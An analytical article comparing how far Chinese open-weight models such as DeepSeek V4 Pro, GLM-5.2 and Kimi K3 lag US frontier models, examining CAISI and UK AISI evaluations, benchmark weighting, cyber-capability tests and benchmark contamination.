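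CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. For the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took, this works out as follows:

| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
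| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. OpenAI's FrontierScience mixes science olympiad questions with open-ended research problems.

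V4 Pro did much worse than Opus on the top three benchmarks in the table. These make up a third of the suite, but weighting by domain gives them half the weight. Opus leads V4 Pro by 4.8 percentage points in a simple average of all nine benchmarks and by 7.7 points in the domain-weighted average. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro grows from 14.4 points to 20.

The logistic curve is steepest near 50%, which further increases the influence of these three benchmarks. If all the tasks within a benchmark were equally hard, these three would supply about two thirds of the information about V4 Pro's ability.

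There is a good case for CAISI's weights. If every benchmark counted equally, three mathematics competitions on which all the leading models score above 90% would count as much as hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench together. But another evaluator could defend different weights and would get a different lag from the same scores.

### Six benchmarks against three

On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, V4 Pro averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 4 points on the first six benchmarks and by 35 on these three. A reader who saw only the six would conclude that V4 Pro had matched a model about two months old, which is what DeepSeek's table implied.

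This split sorts the benchmarks by their results, which exaggerates the contrast. Opus's leads over V4 Pro on the nine benchmarks have a standard deviation of 8.6 points. If they were random draws from a single bell curve that wide, the largest three would still average about 13 points more than the other six. In CAISI's data they average 16 points more, so the contrast alone is weak evidence for two distinct kinds of benchmark.

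Sorting the benchmarks by whether DeepSeek had reported them avoids this problem. Opus leads V4 Pro by an average of 3 points on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, which DeepSeek reported, and by 5.3 on the seven benchmarks it did not. The difference is small because V4 Pro beat Opus on four of those seven, FrontierScience and all three mathematics competitions. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 6.5 points on the two reported benchmarks and 16.7 on the other seven. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks therefore made V4 Pro look closer to both models than it did on the benchmarks left out.

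CAISI's own chart has the fault that I would expect from a launch table's author rather than an evaluator.

 

One panel shows benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. The other shows only the benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags, leaving out those on which it kept up. This selection doesn't affect the eight-month estimate, which uses all nine benchmarks in the suite. According to the caption, CAISI committed to the overall suite beforehand.

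CAISI had changed its benchmark suite since its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That evaluation used eight benchmarks in four domains and did not include the three on which V4 Pro later did badly. Four benchmarks appear in both evaluations: SWE-bench Verified, GPQA, OTIS-AIME 2025 and SMT 2025. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both average about 89% on those four.

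The December results also include GPT-5, the model that CAISI considers V4 Pro's equal. V4 Pro scores higher on all four shared benchmarks, by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 3 to 5 on the others. CAISI may have changed its test settings between the two evaluations, which could account for some of the difference. Otherwise, GPT-5 must have done better on some of the other tests for CAISI to rate the two models equal. CAISI's results table for V4 Pro has no column for GPT-5, so readers can't see which tests those were.

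The evaluator had good reason to update the suite, because MMLU-Pro could no longer separate the leading models. In December, GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and two DeepSeek models all scored between 89% and 90% on it. Choosing the benchmarks in advance stops an evaluator from picking them after seeing a model's scores, but the evaluator could still favour areas where earlier Chinese models had done badly.

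### The critics' objections

Brand and Lambert (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnects. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the passage, attributes the large gap in fitted scores to the same three benchmarks and finds a problem with each. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

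CAISI says it estimated V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the challenges. Other models' results show how hard the remaining challenges are, so the fitted IRT curve can give V4 Pro a probability of solving each one. The sum of those probabilities is its expected score. The method works well if V4 Pro's ability on the challenges it took is a good guide to its ability on the rest. CAISI does not say how large the subset was or how it chose the challenges.

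The missing results have a limited effect on the comparison. If you drop the cyber domain and weight the other four equally, Opus's average lead over V4 Pro falls from 7.7 points to 6.1, and GPT-5.5's falls from 20 to about 15.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 matters even less for the gap. CAISI reports the mean score across tasks, which is not the official method, but it scored all the models that way. Its scores for V4 Pro and Opus can therefore be compared with each other, though not with those on the public leaderboard.

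PortBench is harder to defend against criticism, because no one outside CAISI can check whether its private tasks are fair. CAISI has promised a detailed description, and it also needs to explain how PortBench's results are used in the fit, because PortBench awards partial credit and the published method covers only answers marked right or wrong.

Brand also objects that CAISI gave every model the same simple agent with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller coding tools such as Claude Code. He argues that a fair comparison would give each model its preferred software and prompts. As evidence that simple set-ups understate what models can do, he cites the conversion of Bun, a large software project, from one programming language to another, which changed a million lines. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, which tests this kind of work, so CAISI's agent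 did not make the tasks impossible. The agent could still have lowered V4 Pro's score more than its rivals' scores.

CAISI controlled the agent software and token budgets across models and used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the system prompt and maximum thinking. It also preserved V4 Pro's reasoning between steps. DeepSeek warns that some agent software may fail to do this, and recommends running V4 without reasoning when that happens. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, which makes a basic configuration error unlikely, although GPQA doesn't test the agent software.

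Lambert and his co-author, Brand, both consider the benchmarks imperfect, but Lambert believes the closed models are further ahead than Brand does. Even the sympathetic account in their newsletter describes V4 Pro as apparently underdelivering for its size, based on other users' experience.

CAISI is also part of the US government, and it was evaluating a Chinese competitor. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the agency probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis' index shows a steady rather than widening gap between the two countries. NIST's announcement of an earlier evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, warned that DeepSeek's security shortcomings and censorship might pose risks to US national security. An agency with that concern has a reason to want Chinese models to look weak, but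 it might equally want them to look threatening.

CAISI did publish findings that favour DeepSeek. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. The earlier announcement had listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses. CAISI also published the six results on which V4 Pro matched Opus, and outsiders could not have made most of these criticisms without them.

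Other estimates are mostly shorter than CAISI's. Brand and Lambert cite an ECI-based gap of three to seven months between open and closed models since DeepSeek R1. The UK's AI Security Institute puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Both ranges fall between two months and eight.

### Why the two estimates differ

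Omission explains part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek's table has no cyber benchmark, and V4 Pro did badly on CAISI's. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, but it could have run other cyber tests, such as the two CAISI used in December. It is unknown whether it ran any and withheld the results. DeepSeek has since begun to report cyber results. NVIDIA lists a score of 83.3 on the cyber benchmark CyberGym for the version of V4 Pro released in August, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims the best cyber results of any open model. This could be because DeepSeek publishes cyber scores only when they are good, or because it only recently started working on cyber security.

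V4 Pro and Opus both score at least 90% on GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics competitions, so saturation could hide a real difference between them on those tests. Saturation can't explain their similar scores on FrontierScience, where V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 72%. Both scores leave plenty of room for a stronger model to do better, and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

The harness probably accounts for some of the gap on agentic tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro's score dropped about 0.27 logits more than Opus's between the published results and CAISI's. The same disadvantage would account for 6 or 7 percentage points on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, or nearly half of Opus's lead on each. This is a rough guess from one benchmark, and CAISI gave the models double the token budget on the other two. CAISI does not list ARC-AGI-2 among its agentic tests, so the harness is unlikely to explain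 Opus's 17-point lead there.

Contamination is harder to assess. Opus leads V4 Pro by an average of 16.5 points on the two held-out benchmarks but only 1.4 on the other seven, as you would expect if V4 Pro had trained on public questions. But Opus also leads by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges come from an existing platform, and the two held-out tests cover different skills from the public ones. To separate contamination from a real weakness, CAISI would need a public and a private test of the same skill at the same difficulty, which its suite lacks.

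The remaining possibility is that V4 Pro's abilities are uneven. CAISI's December results provide some independent support for this, because Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese lab, showed a similar combination of strong mathematics and weak cyber skills. It scored slightly above GPT-5 on SMT 2025 (93.1% to 91.8%) but far below it on Cybench (40% to 73.5%), a different set of hacking challenges that CAISI later replaced. The flaws of CTF-Archive-Diamond can't explain the Cybench result, although CAISI ran both evaluations.

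Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to describing the gap between open and closed models with a single number, because it doesn't show which capabilities the models have. A company that needs help with mathematics or science questions would lose little by using V4 Pro instead of Opus 4.6, but one that needs to find security flaws or port software would probably notice a much larger gap. An average of the two gaps would not describe either company's experience.

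## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: cyber tests run by governments

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, doesn't fit the pattern of a lab trailing further in domains where it publishes no scores, at least when the gap is measured in months. V4 Pro might suggest that pattern, because its cyber result was weak and DeepSeek's table had no cyber scores.

CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. The model's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a lag of about four months. The lag was therefore shorter in cyber, for which Z.ai had reported no scores.

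The two-month difference is small. Frontier models are released at irregular intervals, so a lag estimated by matching a model to its nearest predecessor can easily be off by a month or more. CAISI also fitted separate IRT models for overall and cyber ability. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the omission hid a longer lag.

### Coding claims and cyber scores

Z.ai did make a claim about coding. It placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use. Opus 4.7 was then about two months old, so the claim implied a coding lag of two months at most. CAISI measured these scores, in per cent:

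| Benchmark | Domain | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Cyber | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Software | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

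ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model with restricted access. All four models scored at least 95% on each of the three mathematics competitions in the suite.

On the held-out PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and 18 behind Opus 4.6, which CAISI had measured at 60% in its evaluation of V4 Pro. On this test, then, GLM-5.2 had not caught up with a model four months older. The results don't show that Z.ai misreported a score, because it limited its claim to standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI's agent and token budget may have suited GLM-5.2 less well than Z.ai's own set-up. But GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by slightly more on the two software benchmarks (15 points on average), the domain Z.ai advertised, than on the two cyber benchmarks (13 points),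 the domain it omitted.

The order is different in the comparison with GPT-5.5, which GLM-5.2 trailed by an average of 25 points in cyber, 21 in software, 4 in science and 1 in mathematics. A reader who had assumed that the missing cyber scores were low would have been right about the gap in points but wrong about the lag in months. The two measures differ because the cyber frontier moved quickly. In CAISI's tests, the score on CTF-Archive-Diamond rose from 46% for Opus 4.6 in February to 71% for GPT-5.5 in April. A model that matched Opus 4.6 in June was therefore only four months behind it, but 25 points below GPT-5.5.

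Z.ai wasn't hiding a decline when it omitted GLM-5.2's score on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws. The omission looked bad because Z.ai had published a score of 68.7% for the previous model, GLM-5.1, and dropping a benchmark after one model usually suggests a bad result on the next. But My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it gave GLM-5.2's score for comparison as 77.2%, 8.5 points higher than GLM-5.1's. Z.ai may not have run the test by June, or may have thought the result unimpressive beside Anthropic's restricted models.

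Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3, though it had published none for GLM-5.2. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports mixed results against Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0%. In a timed test, it completed 130 tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247. CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged the leading US systems in cyber by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That is the same lag as for GLM-5.2.

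Two models from one developer are too few to establish a rule. They also share a base model, so their lags are hardly independent.

### Why six months is not comparable with eight

CAISI changed its benchmark suite between evaluating V4 Pro, which it put eight months behind overall, and GLM-5.2, which it put six months behind, so the shorter lag may not reflect an improvement. It dropped abstract reasoning, which reduced the number of domains from five to four. The GLM-5.2 assessment describes fifteen benchmarks, including older tests, which is the same number that went into the overall fit, and ARC-AGI-2 is not among them. CAISI also added ExploitBench to the cyber domain.

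ARC-AGI-2 had been one of V4 Pro's weakest results and carried a fifth of the weight. If you leave it out and weight the other four domains equally, Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 Pro falls from 7.7 points to 5.3, and GPT-5.5's falls from 20 to 17. On the later suite, V4 Pro's lag would probably have been less than eight months.

CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December, but much of this apparent progress probably came from the change of tests. On the eight benchmarks with a CAISI score for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 was on average only 1.5 points better, which seems too small a gain to move the match forward by four months. More than half of that gain came from CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the challenges.

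### The UK study of open-weight models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models only on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest level has 18 tasks that a technically minded non-expert could usually solve, and the hardest has eight that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

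The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model carries out a long attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and recorded the average number of steps completed.

| Model | On the short tasks | On "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
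| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's headline figure for the two models is a lag of four to seven months. That range slightly understates V4 Pro's lag, which was more than seven months on "The Last Ones". V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when it came out.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on both AISI's short tasks and CAISI's benchmarks. Because the two institutes used different tasks, this agreement makes the four-month estimate more credible than either result alone. The longer lag on the ranges could mean that open-weight models are worse at sustained work than at separate problems. But AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or lost track of a long task.

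AISI also reports that the lag has narrowed. From its internal evaluations, it estimates that open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind. Outsiders can't check this earlier figure in the same detail, because AISI hadn't published an analysis of the question before. But AISI used the same 70 of its current 96 tasks to compare results over time, which avoids the problem CAISI created by changing its domains.

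AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities, since it tested only cyber ability.

The underestimate may be more than slight. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in its own multi-agent security system and solved 1,265 of CyberGym's 1,506 tasks, or 84.0%. Z.ai had scored 68.7% with the same model in Claude Code, a general programming tool. The 15.3-point difference is about as large as the improvement Z.ai reported from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.3. However, Tencent had an interest in showing that its system helps, and a closed model might gain just as much from it, which would leave the gap between the models unchanged.

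It is also unclear whether equal token limits give models a fair budget, because the cost of a run varies widely. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro could have made about 70 runs for the price of one Opus run. Those extra attempts might shorten its lag, though more tokens in a single run may not help a model that has already stalled.

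### Kimi K3 at launch

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published far more results than Z.ai had for cyber. Its launch post on the Kimi website says K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but leads the other models tested. K3 came first on about seven of Moonshot's 35 tests and second or third on most of the rest, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Moonshot used three agent systems across these tests.

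Outside results broadly agreed. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 scored 57, against 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 for Opus 4.8. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports similar results on two tests of professional work, with K3 above Opus 4.8 on one and second only to Fable 5 on the other. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Arena's voters preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding and placed it level with GPT-5.6 Sol for text. Together, these results suggested a lag of weeks, since Opus 4.8 had been at the frontier only weeks before.

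It is less clear whether Moonshot said anything about cyber. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* names five of the six coding benchmarks in Moonshot's launch presentation, and none of the five is a dedicated cyber test. Most of the 35 tests are still unaccounted for, and cyber results could be among them or in the technical report Moonshot published later in July. K3 is therefore a good case for checking whether general scores predict cyber ability, but a weak one for checking what it means when a lab omits cyber scores. GLM-5.2 is better for that because CAISI looked for cyber scores and found none.

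### The joint UK-US test

A week after the launch, the two governments published a joint finding. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2 and with a group of leading US models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks solved at the highest level, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
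| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact percentages and GLM-5.2's result of zero. K3 completed the whole cyber range in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models did so in six and seven.

K3 was the strongest open-weight model on both tests, but it scored much closer to GLM-5.2 than to the US group. On ExploitBench, the US group's odds of success were about 6.7 times K3's, and K3's were about 1.5 times GLM-5.2's. A reader could not have predicted a gap of 44 percentage points from an index on which K3 trailed the leader by 3 points.

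The institutes did not name the US models in the comparison, as Shen (2026) notes in the *South China Morning Post* article *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The lag therefore cannot be worked out from their release dates, but CAISI's earlier assessment gives a rough lower limit. In that assessment, GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. K3 had not reached that score by mid-July, so it was nearly three months behind or more. The limit is only rough because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two publications, which suggests that the institutes had changed something in the set-up.

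Comparing K3 with Opus 4.8 gives a fairer idea of how uneven K3 is. K3 was a point ahead of Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis' index and about 6 points behind on ExploitBench. That difference between domains is real, but far smaller than the headline gap of 32% against 76%, most of which lies between Opus 4.8 and the newest US models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could explain K3's unevenness. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyber requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few good examples of that work. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 also lags in mathematics, and filters on cyber requests would not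 have removed mathematics. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts doubt the accusation.

### Token budgets and the missing full assessment

The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also objected that all of K3's published scores used maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than similar tests of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. He expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He judged it to be at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, with a median guess of six, but his error bars were wider than usual because few people had yet been able to use the model.

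Whether K3's extra tokens make the comparison unfair depends on what the reader wants to hold equal. The Decoder puts K3's cost at about $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol and about half that of Opus 4.8. K3 therefore keeps most of its standing at equal cost, but it would look worse at equal token use or to someone who cares about speed.

K3's high token use is a disadvantage in the government tests, which cap each run at 100 million tokens. If K3 needs more tokens than its rivals to make the same progress, it will have completed less of the task when it reaches the cap. It finished one run within the cap, but that result doesn't show how much more often it would finish with a larger one.

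The joint assessment is preliminary in other ways too. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a larger margin of error than those for other models. The only other evidence for K3's cyber lag comes from one simulated network. AISI had said it would run its usual tests once the weights were public, and Moonshot released them in late July. The institutes still described the results as preliminary when they last updated their joint page on 12 August.

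### When restricted models count as the frontier

Much of the disagreement over these gaps comes from the choice of reference model. For GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench alone, the gap can be anywhere from 17 to 52 points:

| Reference | Who could use it | Score | GLM-5.2's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Public | 38.1% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Public | 40.7% | 19 points |
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57.2% | 36 points |
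| Leading US models, July | Not stated | 76.2% | 52 points |

The last row uses GLM-5.2's later score of 24.4%. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to trusted cyber defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Counting the model as the frontier makes the most difference in cyber, the domain that led Anthropic to restrict it, and nearly doubles the gap on ExploitBench. Doing so adds only 2 to 4 points on PortBench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, and nothing on CTF-Archive-Diamond or GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5.5 did better.

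Counting a restricted model changes the lag in months only if that model was the first to reach the trailing model's level. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was already public in February. Adding Mythos Preview, from April, therefore widens the gap in points but leaves the lag at four months.

For GLM-5.3, the lag does depend on whether Mythos Preview counts as part of the frontier. GLM-5.3's self-reported 54.4% on ExploitBench is above CAISI's July scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and just below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview counts, the frontier had passed GLM-5.3's level in April, four months before Z.ai launched the model in August. If only public models count, the frontier passed that level later, and the lag is shorter.

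A model can be public without all of its abilities being available to customers. CAISI and AISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which block many cyber requests in the versions that customers use, so an ordinary customer of Opus 4.8 could not get the performance behind its 38.1% score. CNA describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards removed, so Fable 5, a public product, may have the same ability but block customers from using it. GLM-5.2, by contrast, never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks with its normal safeguards on. The scores without safeguards are the right ones for judging how far Z.ai trails Anthropic as a developer, but judging what an open-weight release adds to what people can already get requires scores with safeguards on. The open model may be ahead on that second comparison.

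### Models that nobody outside has tested

Restricted models at least have published scores. Developers also have models that they have not announced, and no public estimate can include these. Suppose a leader finishes its models m months before release and a follower finishes its own n months before release. Then

lag between the labs = lag between released models + m − n

If the measured lag is four months, but the leader waits three months to release a model and the follower waits one, the true lag is six months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the true lag is shorter than the measured one.

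Labs behind the frontier also have unreleased models. According to Moonshot's launch post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code late in K3's development. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after launch for safety work. But the leading labs have had more reason to delay releases because of cyber capabilities, and Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Public estimates of the gap in cyber are therefore more likely to be too small than too large, by an amount that depends on release schedules nobody outside the labs knows.

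## Open models on public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models*, from May 2026, examines whether open-weight models in general look closer to the frontier on benchmarks that their developers could have trained on. Tests of single models can't show this. The paper uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. The best open models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private (held-out) ones.

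The figure for public benchmarks roughly matches the one in Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. Launch tables consist mostly of public benchmarks, so if the figure for private benchmarks is right, a reader who estimates a lag from a launch table may have to nearly double it.

On both sets of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so public benchmarks seem to follow real changes in the lag even if they understate its length.

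### Timing each score threshold

For most benchmarks, the method sets a threshold every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, it counts the months from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open model does. Each count is one data point, dated to the open model's release.

On an invented benchmark, no closed model scores above 38% before September 2024. OpenAI releases o1-preview on 12 September, and it scores 52%, making it the first closed model to reach 40%, 45% and 50%. DeepSeek releases R1 on 20 January 2025, and it scores 47%, making it the first open model to reach 40% and 45%. The lag at both thresholds is the 4.3 months between the two releases, and it counts as one data point because the same two models set both. The lag at 50% keeps growing until an open model reaches that score.

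An open model that makes a big jump also closes gaps that opened long before. A commenter asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, since newer closed models had also outscored it. The researchers replied that the model was less than ten months behind but had closed a ten-month gap. Their average gaps can therefore be longer than the time since the frontier reached an open model's own level. This affects both public and private benchmarks, but it matters more where an evaluator tests few open models, because each one then closes more gaps at once.

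### Models that a benchmark never tested

The method works only if all the important models have been tested on each benchmark, which is rare. If an earlier, untested open model would have passed the threshold, the gap's recorded end date is too late and the measured gap is too long. If the untested model was closed, the recorded start date is too late and the gap is too short. The researchers rejected a threshold if a missing model would probably have changed the gap significantly.

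An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made these judgments and wrote a justification for each. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to add a data point they thought had been excluded too cautiously. Those extra points are the most doubtful. If most of the missing models were open, the extra points will tend to make the lag look too long.

There may also be an error in the other direction. Opus had to estimate whether an untested open model would have passed a threshold on a private benchmark, probably based partly on the model's public scores. If those scores were too high, Opus would have overestimated the model and rejected some long gaps that were real.

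Each benchmark has fewer than seven data points on average, spread over about three years, so a few judgments could noticeably shift the latest estimates. But mistaken judgments could account for the whole difference between public and private benchmarks only if they were common and biased the estimates in different directions on the two sets. The data, code and justifications are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis without the overruled cases.

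### Why the private lag is longer

The study attributes the difference to open developers' training. They may have failed to filter benchmark questions out of their data, trained towards well-known tests, or both. Other causes could produce the same pattern:

| Possible cause | Measured public lag | Measured private lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models memorised test questions | Too short | Little effect |
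| Open developers trained towards known tests | Too short | Too short, but by less |
| Open models' scores came from their developers | Too short | Little effect |
| Outside hosting companies ran open models badly | Too long on some tests | Too long |
| Benchmarks tested more closed models than open ones | Slightly too long | Slightly too long |
| Closed developers had access to private questions | Little effect | Too long |
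| The two sets test different subjects | No error | No error |

Suppose the best closed score on a typical benchmark rises by 30 points a year, or 2.5 points a month. To hide four months of lag, these effects would have to inflate open models' public scores by about 10 points more than closed models' scores.

### Memorised questions

Some open models have clearly memorised test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four open base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the input, along with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA's main set this way, while the base model of DeepSeek V4 Flash reproduced under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

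Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Developer | Original average | With leaked questions marked wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

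ERNIE falls from first place to last in the recalculation. This can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But it misses any question that a model memorised without reproducing it word for word.

Only the first open model to reach a threshold affects the lag, so a badly contaminated model matters only if it was ahead of the other open models. DeepSeek has often been among the leaders, but a drop of 1.5 points is well short of the 10 needed. Closed models may have memorised questions too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark, long a standard part of frontier launches, as increasingly contaminated. Outsiders can't run the same probe on most closed models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

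Splitting one benchmark into public and private parts is a better test for memorisation because both parts cover the same subject. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 1,000 tool-use tasks in half and ran 20 models on both halves. OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and the open models 3.8. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points lower on the public half. The open models were therefore slightly closer to the closed ones on the private half, the opposite of what the 17-benchmark study found.

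This is weak evidence, because only three of the 20 models were open. If the 3.8-point average includes Kimi, the other two, both from Z.ai, gained about 6 points each, more than Google's or Anthropic's models. Memorisation can't fully explain OpenAI's gains either, because they include at least 7 points for o3 Pro, which OpenAI released before the public tasks came out. Bandi and colleagues treat the differences as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination.

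*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, also has public and private questions. Ability estimates from the two sets correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions. But the benchmark was new, so the models may have had little chance to train on those questions.

### Training towards known tests

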